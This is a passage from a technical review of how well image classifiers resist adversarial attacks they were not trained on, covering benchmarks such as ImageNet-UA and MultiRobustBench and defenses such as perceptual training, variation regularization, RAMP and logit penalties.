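$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The limit applies to the hidden variables rather than the pixels. In the Pixel attack, for example, the image is divided into square blocks, and each block has a variable that controls how far its pixels move toward the block's average color. PGD searches for the values of these variables that most increase the classifier's loss, just as it searches for pixel changes in a norm-bounded attack. For Pixel at medium strength, PGD takes 100 steps and keeps the L2 norm of the variables at or below 5.

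This gradient search is far more effective than random search. In one comparison, it cut accuracy to 7.2%, while a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. Unlike the earlier score, it is not divided by the accuracy that training directly against an attack can achieve. Each attack has three strengths, and the published results mostly use the medium one. To check that the attacks left the subject recognizable, Kang and colleagues asked people to choose the right label for pictures from 200 classes, with four people judging each picture. The majority chose correctly for 95.4% of the original pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The Glitch attack was the hardest for people, at 80.2%, and they judged 16% of its pictures too corrupted to label.

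No model came near those figures. In the table, ResNet-50 is an older standard network, ConvNeXt and ViT are newer designs, and DINOv2 is a ViT pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. The last column shows the lowest of the eight accuracies, which union accuracy can't exceed.

| Model | Unaltered pictures (%) | UA2 (%) | Lowest of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
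| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (8/255) | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (5) | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training (4/255) | 76.1 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training (4/255) | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

L2 training again beat L-infinity training on ResNet-50, and Kang and colleagues recommended L2 training as the baseline for later work. However, its whole advantage came from the JPEG attack, on which the L2 model scored 39.7% and the L-infinity model 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the L2 model averaged 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%, so the result is weaker evidence for L2 training than the overall scores suggest.

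ConvNeXt-V2-large had no adversarial training, yet its average accuracy across the eight attacks (UA2) was 19.2%, well above that of either defended ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 39.1% on Elastic and 34.4% on Wood, but 4.0% on Snow and zero on JPEG. An attacker who can run all eight attacks will choose JPEG and succeed every time. The model also scored zero under L-infinity noise, which seems to exploit a similar weakness to JPEG, since the other models in the comparison that scored zero on one also scored zero on the other. ConvNeXt-V2-large therefore resists several large, visible distortions but has no defense against fine noise, a difference that its average does not show.

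DINOv2 has the best average and the best minimum. (A shorter table in the same paper gives its UA2 as 27.2%, but its eight accuracies average 27.7%.) There is some reason to doubt both its average and its minimum. Under L-infinity noise, PGD left DINOv2 with 16.7% accuracy at a limit of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, although the second limit is four times as large. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. The more likely explanation for DINOv2's small drop is that PGD's search stalled.

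Kang and colleagues checked this with two stronger searches from AutoAttack. DINOv2 fell to 0.0% at every limit, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only three to six points. They reported results from the stronger searches only for L-infinity noise, and the eight core attacks all rely on PGD. DINOv2's 27.7% is therefore an upper bound that may be far too high, and the adversarially trained ViT, at 25.8%, could be more robust.

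Kang and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-UA, on which scores are much higher. An ordinary model scored 7.4%, one with L-infinity training 41.5% and one with L2 training 45.8%. Two more models, trained on 50 million synthetic pictures with limits half as large, scored 51.5% and 51.2%. The purpose-built defenses they tried scored about the same, at most 51.1%. The same kind of L-infinity training gives 10.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, so a good result on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that a method will work on larger pictures with more classes.

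### MultiRobustBench

ImageNet-UA gives each model one score at one set of attack strengths. Dai and colleagues wanted to compare defenses across many strengths and to report the worst case as well as the average. In 2023 they tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack: L1, L2, L-infinity, two forms of JPEG, an attack limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS, the color-shifting attack ReColor, and the spatial attacks StAdv and Elastic. They used 20 strengths of each type, for a total of 180 attacks. None of the models had trained on all of them, and the top-ranked models had trained on at most about 12%.

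The competitiveness ratio (CR) compares a model h with the best accuracy that direct training achieves, as UAR does, but it makes the comparison separately for every attack P:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)} .$$

Here acc(h, P) is the model's accuracy under the attack. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, acc*(P), Dai and colleagues trained three small ResNet-18 networks directly on the attack and averaged their accuracies. A larger network can do better than these, so the ratio can exceed 100.

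The order of dividing and averaging affects the score. Suppose direct training reaches 80% accuracy against a weak form of an attack and 10% against a strong form, and the model under test reaches 60% and 1%. UAR divides the sum of the model's accuracies by the sum of the direct-training accuracies, which gives 61/90, or about 68%. CR divides the accuracies at each strength, which gives 75% and 10%, then averages them to get 42.5%. UAR gives most of the weight to weak attacks because accuracies are higher against them, so a collapse at high strength has little effect on the score.

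The MultiRobustBench website ranks 16 models by both average and worst-case score. The best average score is 67.76, from a model trained on all three norms with extra data, while the best worst-case score is 3.30. Scores are relative to the accuracy of direct training, which can't exceed 100%. Each model therefore gets at most 3.3% of the pictures right under at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

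The comparison with guessing is a little unfair, because an attacker cannot change the output of a classifier that ignores the picture. A program that labels everything "cat" is right 10% of the time whatever the attacker does, which would put it first in the worst-case ranking. The three models that lead that ranking also have the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures, about 72%, compared with 88.9% for the model that ranks first on average. Worst-case scores this low do not separate defenses well, but they show that every defense tested failed against at least one attack.

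### Why spatial attacks did the most damage

Elastic and StAdv lowered the scores most. The highest average ratio for any model was 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv, and neither came from the three models with the highest overall averages.

The most likely reason is that none of the 16 models was trained on images whose parts had moved. Thirteen were trained on norm-bounded attacks, two on attacks limited by LPIPS, and one without any attacks. Moving a long edge by one pixel can turn many dark pixels bright, a change well outside the limits used in training. There is also some theoretical reason to expect a conflict between resisting noise and resisting displacement.

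Dai and colleagues added Elastic, a spatial attack, to the training of a model that otherwise trained on LPIPS-limited attacks. For each picture, they used whichever attack raised the loss more. The model's scores developed in much the same way as without Elastic. One experiment can't show whether training on the two attacks truly conflicts or whether they were just mixed poorly, but this result counts against the idea that spatial attacks are hard only because the models hadn't been trained on them.

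Elastic also explains most of what Dai and colleagues found when they varied the amount of training and data. They trained models for 200 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and tested them every five. Average CR generally rose throughout. With LPIPS-limited training, the worst-case ratio rose for every attack type except Elastic, where it fell. This lowered the worst-case score, which takes the minimum. With L-infinity or L2 training, the worst-case score dropped within the first 50 epochs and then levelled off. Part of that early drop is harmless, because an untrained network gets about 10% right under any attack by guessing and loses that accuracy as soon as it starts to use the picture.

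Training on a million extra synthetic images had a similarly mixed effect. Average CR improved for every kind of training tested. With LPIPS-limited training, the extra images raised worst-case ratios for the three norms, both JPEG attacks and LPIPS itself. These six types make up two thirds of the attacks, so the average rose. Ratios for StAdv and ReColor dropped noticeably and the ratio for Elastic did not improve, so the overall worst case did not change. For L2 training, the extra images made the worst case worse. The worst case improved only with training on all three norms together.

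More data and longer training seem to help a model resist attacks similar to those it trains on. Most attacks in the benchmark are similar to the training attacks, but the worst-case score depends on the attack least similar to them.

### Larger models and more pretraining

A developer can also start from a bigger model, or from one already trained on a large collection of pictures, which is called pretraining. In the first ImageNet-UA study, Kang and colleagues found that pretraining helped modestly. An ordinary ResNeXt-101 network had an mUAR of 13.4, and one that had also trained on about a billion pictures had 19.0. AugMix, a method that randomly distorts and blends the training pictures and takes little compute, helped a ResNet-50 more, raising its mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2.

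Later models gained more from pretraining. On the 2023 benchmark, Kang and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt. The second adds self-supervised pretraining (learning from unlabeled images) and a new normalization layer.

| Parameters | First generation, UA2 (%) | Second generation, UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

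Larger size and the new training both helped, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pretraining and how much from the new layer. Increasing size alone also gives diminishing returns, as the still larger "huge" version scored 17.7%. None of these changes protects against L-infinity noise, under which the large and huge second-generation models score zero.

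Size had the opposite effect in MultiRobustBench. Dai and colleagues adversarially trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the two smaller ones usually had better average and worst-case scores, even when the largest was the most accurate on unaltered pictures. They suggested that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. After LPIPS-limited training, however, larger networks did better against StAdv and ReColor. The two benchmarks' results may differ because size helps mainly when there is enough varied data. The ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and the ConvNeXt models on much larger collections. This explanation is a guess, because the models also differ in design and in whether they had adversarial training.

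*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested the combination of pretraining and adversarial training on a much larger scale. The researchers took 40 pretrained models and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on six small datasets, including ones of flowers, cars and satellite pictures. They used every combination of two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures, which gave 1,440 configurations. They trained every configuration against L-infinity noise with a limit of 4/255, then tested it on unaltered pictures, on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

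The best model was a ConvNeXt with about 90 million parameters, pretrained on labeled pictures from the full ImageNet collection. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five conditions. It used the TRADES loss, which trains the model to classify the original picture correctly and penalizes it for giving a different prediction on the attacked version. Large models beat small ones when the whole network could train for 50 epochs. Networks built on convolution, an older design that scans for local patterns, generally beat those built on attention, the design behind ViT.

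Large models that ranked high in one condition tended to rank high in the others, with an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.61 for small models. A good L-infinity result is therefore a less reliable sign that a small model will do well in the other conditions. Models whose pretraining had included adversarial attacks were best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer, but after a full 50 epochs they ranked ninth at best. Developers with little computing power may therefore want a different starting model from those with plenty.

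The study is valuable for its breadth, but its held-out attacks are mild. Of the five conditions, one has no attack and another is the training attack, which leaves two other norms and the common corruptions. Common corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular model. When Kang and colleagues ran their core attacks with random variables instead of optimized ones, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and an L2-trained one 43.2%. Under the optimized versions the order reversed, with scores of 1.6% and 13.9%. A model that handles random snow and blur well may therefore be the worse choice against an attacker. The study's only spatial attack is a random elastic distortion among the corruptions, so it does not show whether the best configurations would withstand the attacks that did the most damage in MultiRobustBench.

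### How much the attack strengths decide

Benchmark designers must choose how strong each attack is, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. In 2019, Kang and colleagues described a model trained against very large L2 changes that seemed well defended against weak Elastic attacks but had no protection against strong ones. A researcher who tested only one weak setting would have reported that robustness carries over from L2 to Elastic attacks.

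An earlier version of the benchmark used two rules to set the range of strengths for each attack. The weakest setting barely lowers the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. The strongest either pushes such a model below 25% accuracy or begins to confuse people. The 2023 version replaced these rules with three fixed levels, and most published comparisons use only the middle one.

Attacks that are too strong also distort the result. The strongest L-infinity attack in MultiRobustBench has a limit of 0.1, or 25.5/255. This is more than three times the usual limit and about the size at which changes to an image start to mislead people, but the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Dividing a model's accuracy by that of a model trained directly on the attack corrects for some of the added difficulty, but not for wrong labels. The worst-case score is the more easily distorted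 of the two scores, because a single attack at a single strength can determine it.

One remedy is to report the whole curve of accuracy against attack strength. Dai and colleagues found the smallest strength at which the attack succeeds on each picture, and their website plots the resulting curves. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also drops fixed limits. It combines several minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model.

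### Designed attacks and real attackers

These benchmarks include only attacks that researchers could write as smooth functions, so that gradients can guide the search. This makes the tests fast and repeatable but leaves out much of what real attackers do. For example, a pirate can film a television screen, or an advertiser can redesign an ad, without optimizing hidden variables under a norm. The benchmarks' wood grain and colored polygons still represent strange, visible distortions in general, and a model that fails on all of them is unlikely to be safe against cruder tricks. But passing shows only that a model resists attacks that a few people selected, and nobody knows how well those represent future attacks.

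The benchmarks are also harsher than real life in that they give the attacker full access to the model. Kang and colleagues measured the effect of this access using 1,000 images. Attacks computed directly on a small ViT reduced its accuracy to 6.5%. When they computed the attacks on a ResNet-50 instead and tested the ViT on the resulting images, its accuracy was 60.0%, not far below the 69.2% it kept under random, unoptimized distortions. Full access is still the right assumption for a security test when attackers may obtain the model or a close copy. But a low UA2 score doesn't mean that an attacker without that access would succeed nearly as often as one with it.

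The amount of computation required also limits the tests. MultiRobustBench needed 2,880 evaluations for its 16 models. Dai and colleagues limited their leaderboard to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, because running the same attacks on large networks or on ImageNet would require a great deal of computation.

### When the test attacks become training attacks

A benchmark can measure resistance to unforeseen attacks only if defenders do not train on its test attacks. In both versions of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues asked defenders not to train on them, but the code is public and nothing prevents it. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 21 attacks, of which 17 come from ImageNet-UA, including all eight of its core attacks. This is legitimate work, and they describe it as addressing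 a different problem, in which the defender knows every attack in advance. But a UA2 score for one of their models would not measure resistance to unforeseen attacks.

In a preliminary experiment, they took a CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity training, trained it for only three epochs on one further attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed under each of the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved accuracy under most of the ImageNet-UA attacks. Training on ImageNet-UA attacks tended to lower accuracy under norm-bounded ones, and across all pairs the losses outweighed the gains. A better training schedule may improve these results, but a defender can't assume that training on more attacks will steadily widen protection.

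A designer can tune a defense to the core attacks without training on them, for example by testing ten variants on those attacks and publishing the best. This is harder to detect than training on the attacks. Croce and colleagues worried that defenses would adapt to AutoAttack in this way, and they invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks against models on their leaderboard. ImageNet-UA includes eleven extra attacks, which help only if designers tune on them and save the eight core attacks for the final test. A stricter arrangement would keep some attacks secret and have a third party run them, but this would make results harder to reproduce.

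The rules of these benchmarks also exclude some of the types of defense in the 2021 list. RobustBench and MultiRobustBench accept only models that always give the same answer for the same picture, have usable gradients and do not run an optimization while classifying. Croce and colleagues had good reason for these rules, because many defenses that broke them had only made gradient attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. But the rules would often also exclude defenses that adjust to each input at test time. These defenses have no standard test, so someone has to design an adaptive attack by hand for each one.

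## Training image classifiers to resist attacks they have not seen

Most attempts to improve on plain L2 or L-infinity training still alternate between attacking the model and updating it, but change one part of that process. Some widen the set of image changes the model trains against, others add a penalty to the loss, and one alters the training images themselves. A separate group of defenses tries to remove the attack from the image before classifying it. Most of these ideas date from 2020 to 2024, and work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines them or tests them against more attacks.

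### Limiting what a person would notice

Perceptual adversarial training, the oldest of these methods, limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images instead of a norm of the change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted to train against every change too small for a person to notice, whatever its type. Nobody can compute the set of such changes exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS.

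To measure the LPIPS distance between two pictures, a program feeds each one through an image network and records the output of every layer. It rescales these outputs so that large layers don't dominate, then joins them into one long list of numbers, φ(x). The distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the two lists:

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2 .$$

The attack then searches for an altered picture x̃ that maximizes

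$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

L is the classifier's loss. The second term is zero while the picture stays within the limit ε and grows at a rate set by λ once the picture exceeds it. The full attack tries several values of λ, then moves the picture back inside the limit. A faster version for training skips both steps, so training with it is nearly as quick as ordinary adversarial training.

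Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS distance against human judgment. Participants saw a photograph and a second version of it for one second each, and said whether the two were the same. Attacks that people noticed more often had larger average LPIPS distances, with a correlation of 0.94 across seven attacks at three strengths. Different types of attack that were about equally noticeable had similar LPIPS distances, but their L2 and L-infinity norms varied widely. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover all of them, whereas a norm limit large enough to cover them would make training fail.

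The table compares two ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Accuracy after L2 training (%) | Accuracy after perceptual training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| L-infinity | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| StAdv | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| ReColor | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| Union of these five attacks | 12.3 | 32.5 |
| LPIPS-limited | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training more than doubled union accuracy over five attacks not used in training. The improvement came entirely from StAdv and ReColor, since the model did slightly worse than the L2 model on the other three attacks.

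On CIFAR-10, the comparison between perceptual and direct training depends on how much accuracy on unaltered pictures a developer will give up. A model trained directly on L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks, using the worst attack for each picture, had a union accuracy of 21.4% and an accuracy of 84.0% on unaltered pictures. Two perceptually trained models were trained without any of these attacks. One reached a union accuracy of 27.8% in a quarter of the training time, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.6%. The other kept 82.4% on unaltered pictures and had a union accuracy of 21.9%, about the same as direct training.

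The last row of the first table shows the method's main weakness. The model was trained against LPIPS-limited attacks found with a fast search, but the full version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The mismatch was even clearer on CIFAR-10, where a model trained with an LPIPS limit of 1 had 9.8% accuracy under a limit of only 0.5. The fast search apparently missed many of the most damaging changes.

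Dai and colleagues added in 2022 that the set of image changes allowed by the LPIPS limit includes much of what the other attacks can do. On this view, perceptual training succeeds because it covers a broad set of subtle changes in advance. This gives little reason to expect protection from a conspicuous sticker or fog, which lie outside the set.

### Penalizing differences between altered copies

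Variation regularization, which Dai and colleagues introduced in the same 2022 paper, keeps the usual training attack and adds a penalty to the loss. The reasoning comes from their bound on the harm a new attack can add. For each training picture, PGD looks for the two allowed versions whose logits differ most, and the training loss becomes

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(x',y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2 .$$

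The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second is large when the attacker can change the logits a lot, even if the model's answer stays correct. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

Dai and colleagues tested small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured union accuracy over the training attack, larger L2 and L-infinity attacks, StAdv and ReColor.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered pictures (%) | Training attack (%) | Union (%) |
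|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| L-infinity | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |

The penalty didn't weaken protection against the training attack, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by three points after L2 training and ten after L-infinity training. Gains were smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty raised union accuracy from 0.4% to 3.1% after L2 training and from 2.4% to 3.5% after L-infinity training.

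Adding the penalty to perceptual training partly corrected that method's weakness. With an LPIPS limit of 0.5 in training, union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy under the full LPIPS-limited attack rose from 2.2% to 29.7%. The largest improvement was again on StAdv, where accuracy rose from 5.8% to 44.9%. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks fell by about seven points each.

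Kang and colleagues later tested both methods on attacks that the methods' inventors hadn't used during development. On 100 ImageNet classes, they reported average accuracy over the eight core attacks (UA2) as 22.6% for the best norm-trained model, 26.2% for perceptual training and 29.5% for perceptual training with the penalty. Their appendix, however, lists an L2-trained model at 25.0%, which would reduce the gain from perceptual training alone from 3.6 points to 1.2. Perceptual training with the penalty would still lead that model by 4.5 points, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 69.4% compared with 71.6% for the L2 model and 75.0% for perceptual training alone.

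These gains are much smaller than the earlier results suggested. One likely reason is the choice of attacks. The eight core attacks include Elastic, a modified StAdv, but no counterpart to ReColor, and several put large visible shapes or textures over the picture.

### Learned noise and blended pictures

Another method from 2021 is the Meta Noise Generator, built by Divyam Madaan and colleagues. It is a second network that learns to produce training noise that makes the classifier more robust to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. They designed it for attacks the defender knows, so the ImageNet-UA attacks test it beyond its intended use.

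Kang and colleagues reported that this method raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best norm-trained model. The 51.1% may well be right, but the 21.4% is a poor baseline. In their appendix, it belongs to a model listed as trained against L2 changes of up to 2, which classified 95.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. An undefended model classified 95.8% correctly, while one trained against L2 changes of up to 1 managed only 82.3%. Training against larger changes should have reduced accuracy further, so the 95.5% model may have had a different limit from the one listed, or its training may have gone wrong.

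The same paper reports better baselines. An L-infinity model in the same table scored 39.8%, and an L2 model elsewhere in the paper scored 45.8%. Learned noise therefore gains about 11 points over the first and 5 over the second, instead of nearly 30. Norm-trained models with 50 million synthetic training pictures scored about the same as the learned-noise model and did better on unaltered pictures, so a developer who can generate enough pictures may not need the noise generator.

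PixMix blends training photographs with intricate images such as fractals, without using any attack. It was designed to make classifiers safer in general. Kang and colleagues combined it with L-infinity training on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered pictures (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix only | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
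| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix added 7.8 points at the smaller limit and 6.0 at the larger one. It also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures at both limits, which is rare among these methods. The comparison is easy to interpret because the paired models used the same type of network and training attack. However, it covers only CIFAR-10, and UA2 doesn't measure the worst case.

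Blending training pictures without adversarial training improves robustness much less. On full ImageNet, CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. Most of the gain came from the Elastic and Wood attacks. Accuracy was still 0.2% under the JPEG attack and 0.1% under the Kaleidoscope attack.

### Training against three norms

Training a model against attacks in several norms may also help it resist attacks outside those norms, but this is difficult because training against one norm can weaken robustness to another. Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that a model trained against L-infinity attacks lost much of its robustness to them after one more pass through the training images with L1 attacks.

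RAMP addresses this with an extra loss. For each picture, it generates an L-infinity attack and an L1 attack. If the model still classifies the L-infinity version correctly, the loss pulls its prediction on the L1 version toward that correct prediction. The loss skips pictures whose L-infinity version the model gets wrong, so it doesn't reinforce those mistakes. RAMP also trains on whichever of the two attacks raises the ordinary loss more. L2 attacks don't need to be treated separately at the usual limits, because training on L1 and L-infinity attacks together covers most of them.

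When used to train a model from scratch, RAMP also includes a step meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered pictures. In each pass, it trains one copy of the model on unaltered pictures and another on attacked ones, then compares how the weights changed in each layer. If the two changes point in broadly similar directions, it adds part of the change from the unaltered pictures to the change from the attacked ones, and if they conflict, it uses only the change from the attacked ones.

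Against known attacks, Jiang and Singh's best CIFAR-10 model had a union accuracy of 53.3% over the three norms, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method, E-AT, on the same network. On ImageNet, the figures were 29.1% and 23.4%. To test protection against new attacks, they ran six on CIFAR-10: Fog, Snow, Gabor, Elastic, JPEG and an L0 attack, which limits how many pixels can change.

| Training | Average over six held-out attacks (%) | Union over six held-out attacks (%) |
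|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| L2 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| L-infinity | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| Three norms, E-AT | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| Three norms, worst attack for each picture | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| Three norms, RAMP | 50.9 | 26.1 |

Most of the benefit came from training on more than one norm. Training on the worst of the three raised union accuracy by 5.3 points over L-infinity training, and RAMP's refinements added another 1.7. L2 training, the baseline that Kang and colleagues recommended, had a higher average accuracy than L-infinity training but a lower union accuracy. A defender who expects attackers to choose their method might therefore prefer the L-infinity model to the L2 model, at least against this set of attacks.

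### A logit penalty under four attacks and under twelve

Dai and colleagues returned to penalties in 2025 with a simpler version of variation regularization. The new penalty measures how far an attack can move the logits from those of the unaltered picture:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

Here m is the number of training images and C is the set of changes the defender trains against. A single gradient step approximates the maximum, which reduces computation. The penalty was meant to prepare a model for retraining on new attacks, but it also helps before any retraining.

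The researchers trained two wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks only, one with the penalty at strength 1 and one without it. They then tested both on L2 and three held-out attacks.

| Test | L2 training (%) | L2 training with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 91.17 | 89.43 |
| L2 | 69.70 | 69.84 |
| StAdv | 2.08 | 48.23 |
| L-infinity | 28.41 | 34.00 |
| ReColor | 44.94 | 65.46 |
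| Union of the four attacks | 1.24 | 31.27 |

The method raised the share of pictures the model classified correctly when the attacker could choose the attack from almost none to nearly a third, while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than two points. No other method in this section produced such a large gain with so little loss of ordinary accuracy. Training time rose from 8.68 to 17.17 hours, but these figures count only the time up to each model's best epoch, so the increase also reflects how late that epoch came.

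A second experiment tested the same idea on twelve attacks, the earlier four plus the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. The logit penalty now had a strength of 0.5. Dai and colleagues also tried a penalty that needs less compute because it measures how far random noise moves the logits instead of searching for a harmful change. The averages over the core eight in this table are calculated from their results for each attack.

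| Training | Unaltered (%) | StAdv (%) | Average over the core eight (%) | Union of twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 49.6 | 0.10 |
| L2, logit penalty | 89.6 | 17.4 | 51.8 | 5.94 |
| L2, random-noise penalty | 88.3 | 26.2 | 51.2 | 6.23 |
| L-infinity | 85.5 | 6.3 | 51.4 | 1.31 |
| L-infinity, logit penalty | 83.2 | 19.5 | 51.3 | 5.52 |
| L-infinity, random-noise penalty | 78.0 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 8.36 |

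The best union accuracy is 8.36%, so an attacker with all twelve attacks could defeat that model on more than nine pictures in ten. The wider test explains only part of the L2 model's drop from 31.27% to 5.94%. With the weaker penalty, its accuracy under StAdv alone was 17.4%, and its union accuracy over the original four attacks can't have been higher than that. Adding eight attacks therefore accounts for at most about 11.5 of the 25 points lost. The rest must come from other differences between the two experiments, of which the penalty strength is the most obvious.

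Penalty strength may not be the only difference. The two L2 models without a penalty should be nearly identical, and they have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered pictures, but one scored 44.9% under ReColor and the other 33.7%. This 11-point gap suggests that small differences in these tables mean little.

The stronger penalty would probably not have done well on all twelve attacks, because the penalty barely helped against the added attacks where the model was weak. At a strength of 0.5, it raised accuracy from 15.0% to 22.5% under Pixel and from 24.6% to 28.7% under Snow, but slightly lowered it under Kaleidoscope, from 30.1% to 28.8%. Unless doubling the strength had a much larger effect on Pixel, that attack alone would keep union accuracy well below 31%.

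The penalties look less effective when judged by average accuracy over the core eight attacks than by union accuracy. The logit penalty raised the L2 model's core-eight average by about two points, while accuracy under StAdv and ReColor rose by about 17 points each. Neither penalty improved the core-eight average for L-infinity models. The L-infinity model with the best union accuracy had the lowest core-eight average of the three, but it gained so much on StAdv that its worst-case accuracy still improved.

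Perceptual training showed the same pattern, as did variation regularization against StAdv. All three methods help a great deal against subtle warping, and two of them do against recoloring, but they help much less against the larger distortions in ImageNet-UA. Researchers working on unforeseen attacks have used StAdv and ReColor as standard tests since 2020, so designers may have come to favor methods that resist those two attacks.

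The StAdv results also depend on how well the attack searches. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack or parts of it for the norm-bounded attacks, but only a 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor. In 2018, Logan Engstrom and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing, which also pulled together the logits of clean and attacked pictures, and found that a longer search reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%. The newer penalty held up under AutoAttack for L2 noise, so it doesn't fully share that weakness, but a stronger StAdv search would be worth running to check the 48% figure.

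### Newer training methods

Some of the latest work generalizes across attacks of different sizes but keeps the type of attack fixed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) presents a network that takes the expected maximum attack size as an extra input. A small module uses that number to rescale and shift the network's internal features, so the same model can be more robust when the number is high and more accurate when it is zero.

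The network was trained on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. At a limit of 6/255, which was not used in training, it scored 57.6%, compared with 54.5% for the best ordinary adversarially trained model. It was also ahead at 5/255 and 7/255. The network works best when it is given the attack's strength, but even when set to 8/255 every time, it averaged 73.1% over the five training limits, against 69.8% for a model trained only at 8/255. This is a practical improvement for a defender facing a familiar attack of uncertain strength. It doesn't address new types of attack, whose limits may not be measured in the same units.

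The 2025 workshop paper *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* describes a method that takes a model that already resists norm-bounded attacks and trains it further on a changing mixture of attacks. The method, calibrated adversarial sampling, first tests the model's robustness on individual pictures, then runs a short warm-up, and then adjusts how often it draws each attack to keep protection balanced. The paper reports better overall robustness with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the model has trained on the attacks in the mixture, so results on them show only how well a defender can add protection after learning of an attack.

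Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, changed the statistics of a network's weights instead of the attacks. Their method penalizes correlation between the weights, which it estimates from correlations among the outputs of each layer. They justify it with a bound on how much a model's error under attack can grow between the training pictures and new ones. The bound assumes the same attack on both sets of pictures, so the theory predicts better protection on unfamiliar pictures but does not cover unfamiliar attacks. They also tested the method against attacks under several norms, which is still a narrow range compared with ImageNet-UA.

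### Cleaning the picture first

S2O acts during training, and Jin and colleagues note that developers can combine it with adversarial purification, which is meant to turn an attacked picture back into a clean one before it reaches the classifier. Purification is appealing for unforeseen attacks because the cleaning model learns only what ordinary pictures look like, so its designer doesn't have to choose an attack to train against.

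The best-known version is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove random noise from images step by step. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, runs the diffusion model to recover a clean image, and passes that to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues tested it on L-infinity, L2 and StAdv attacks without retraining it for any of them, and reported better results than adversarial training.

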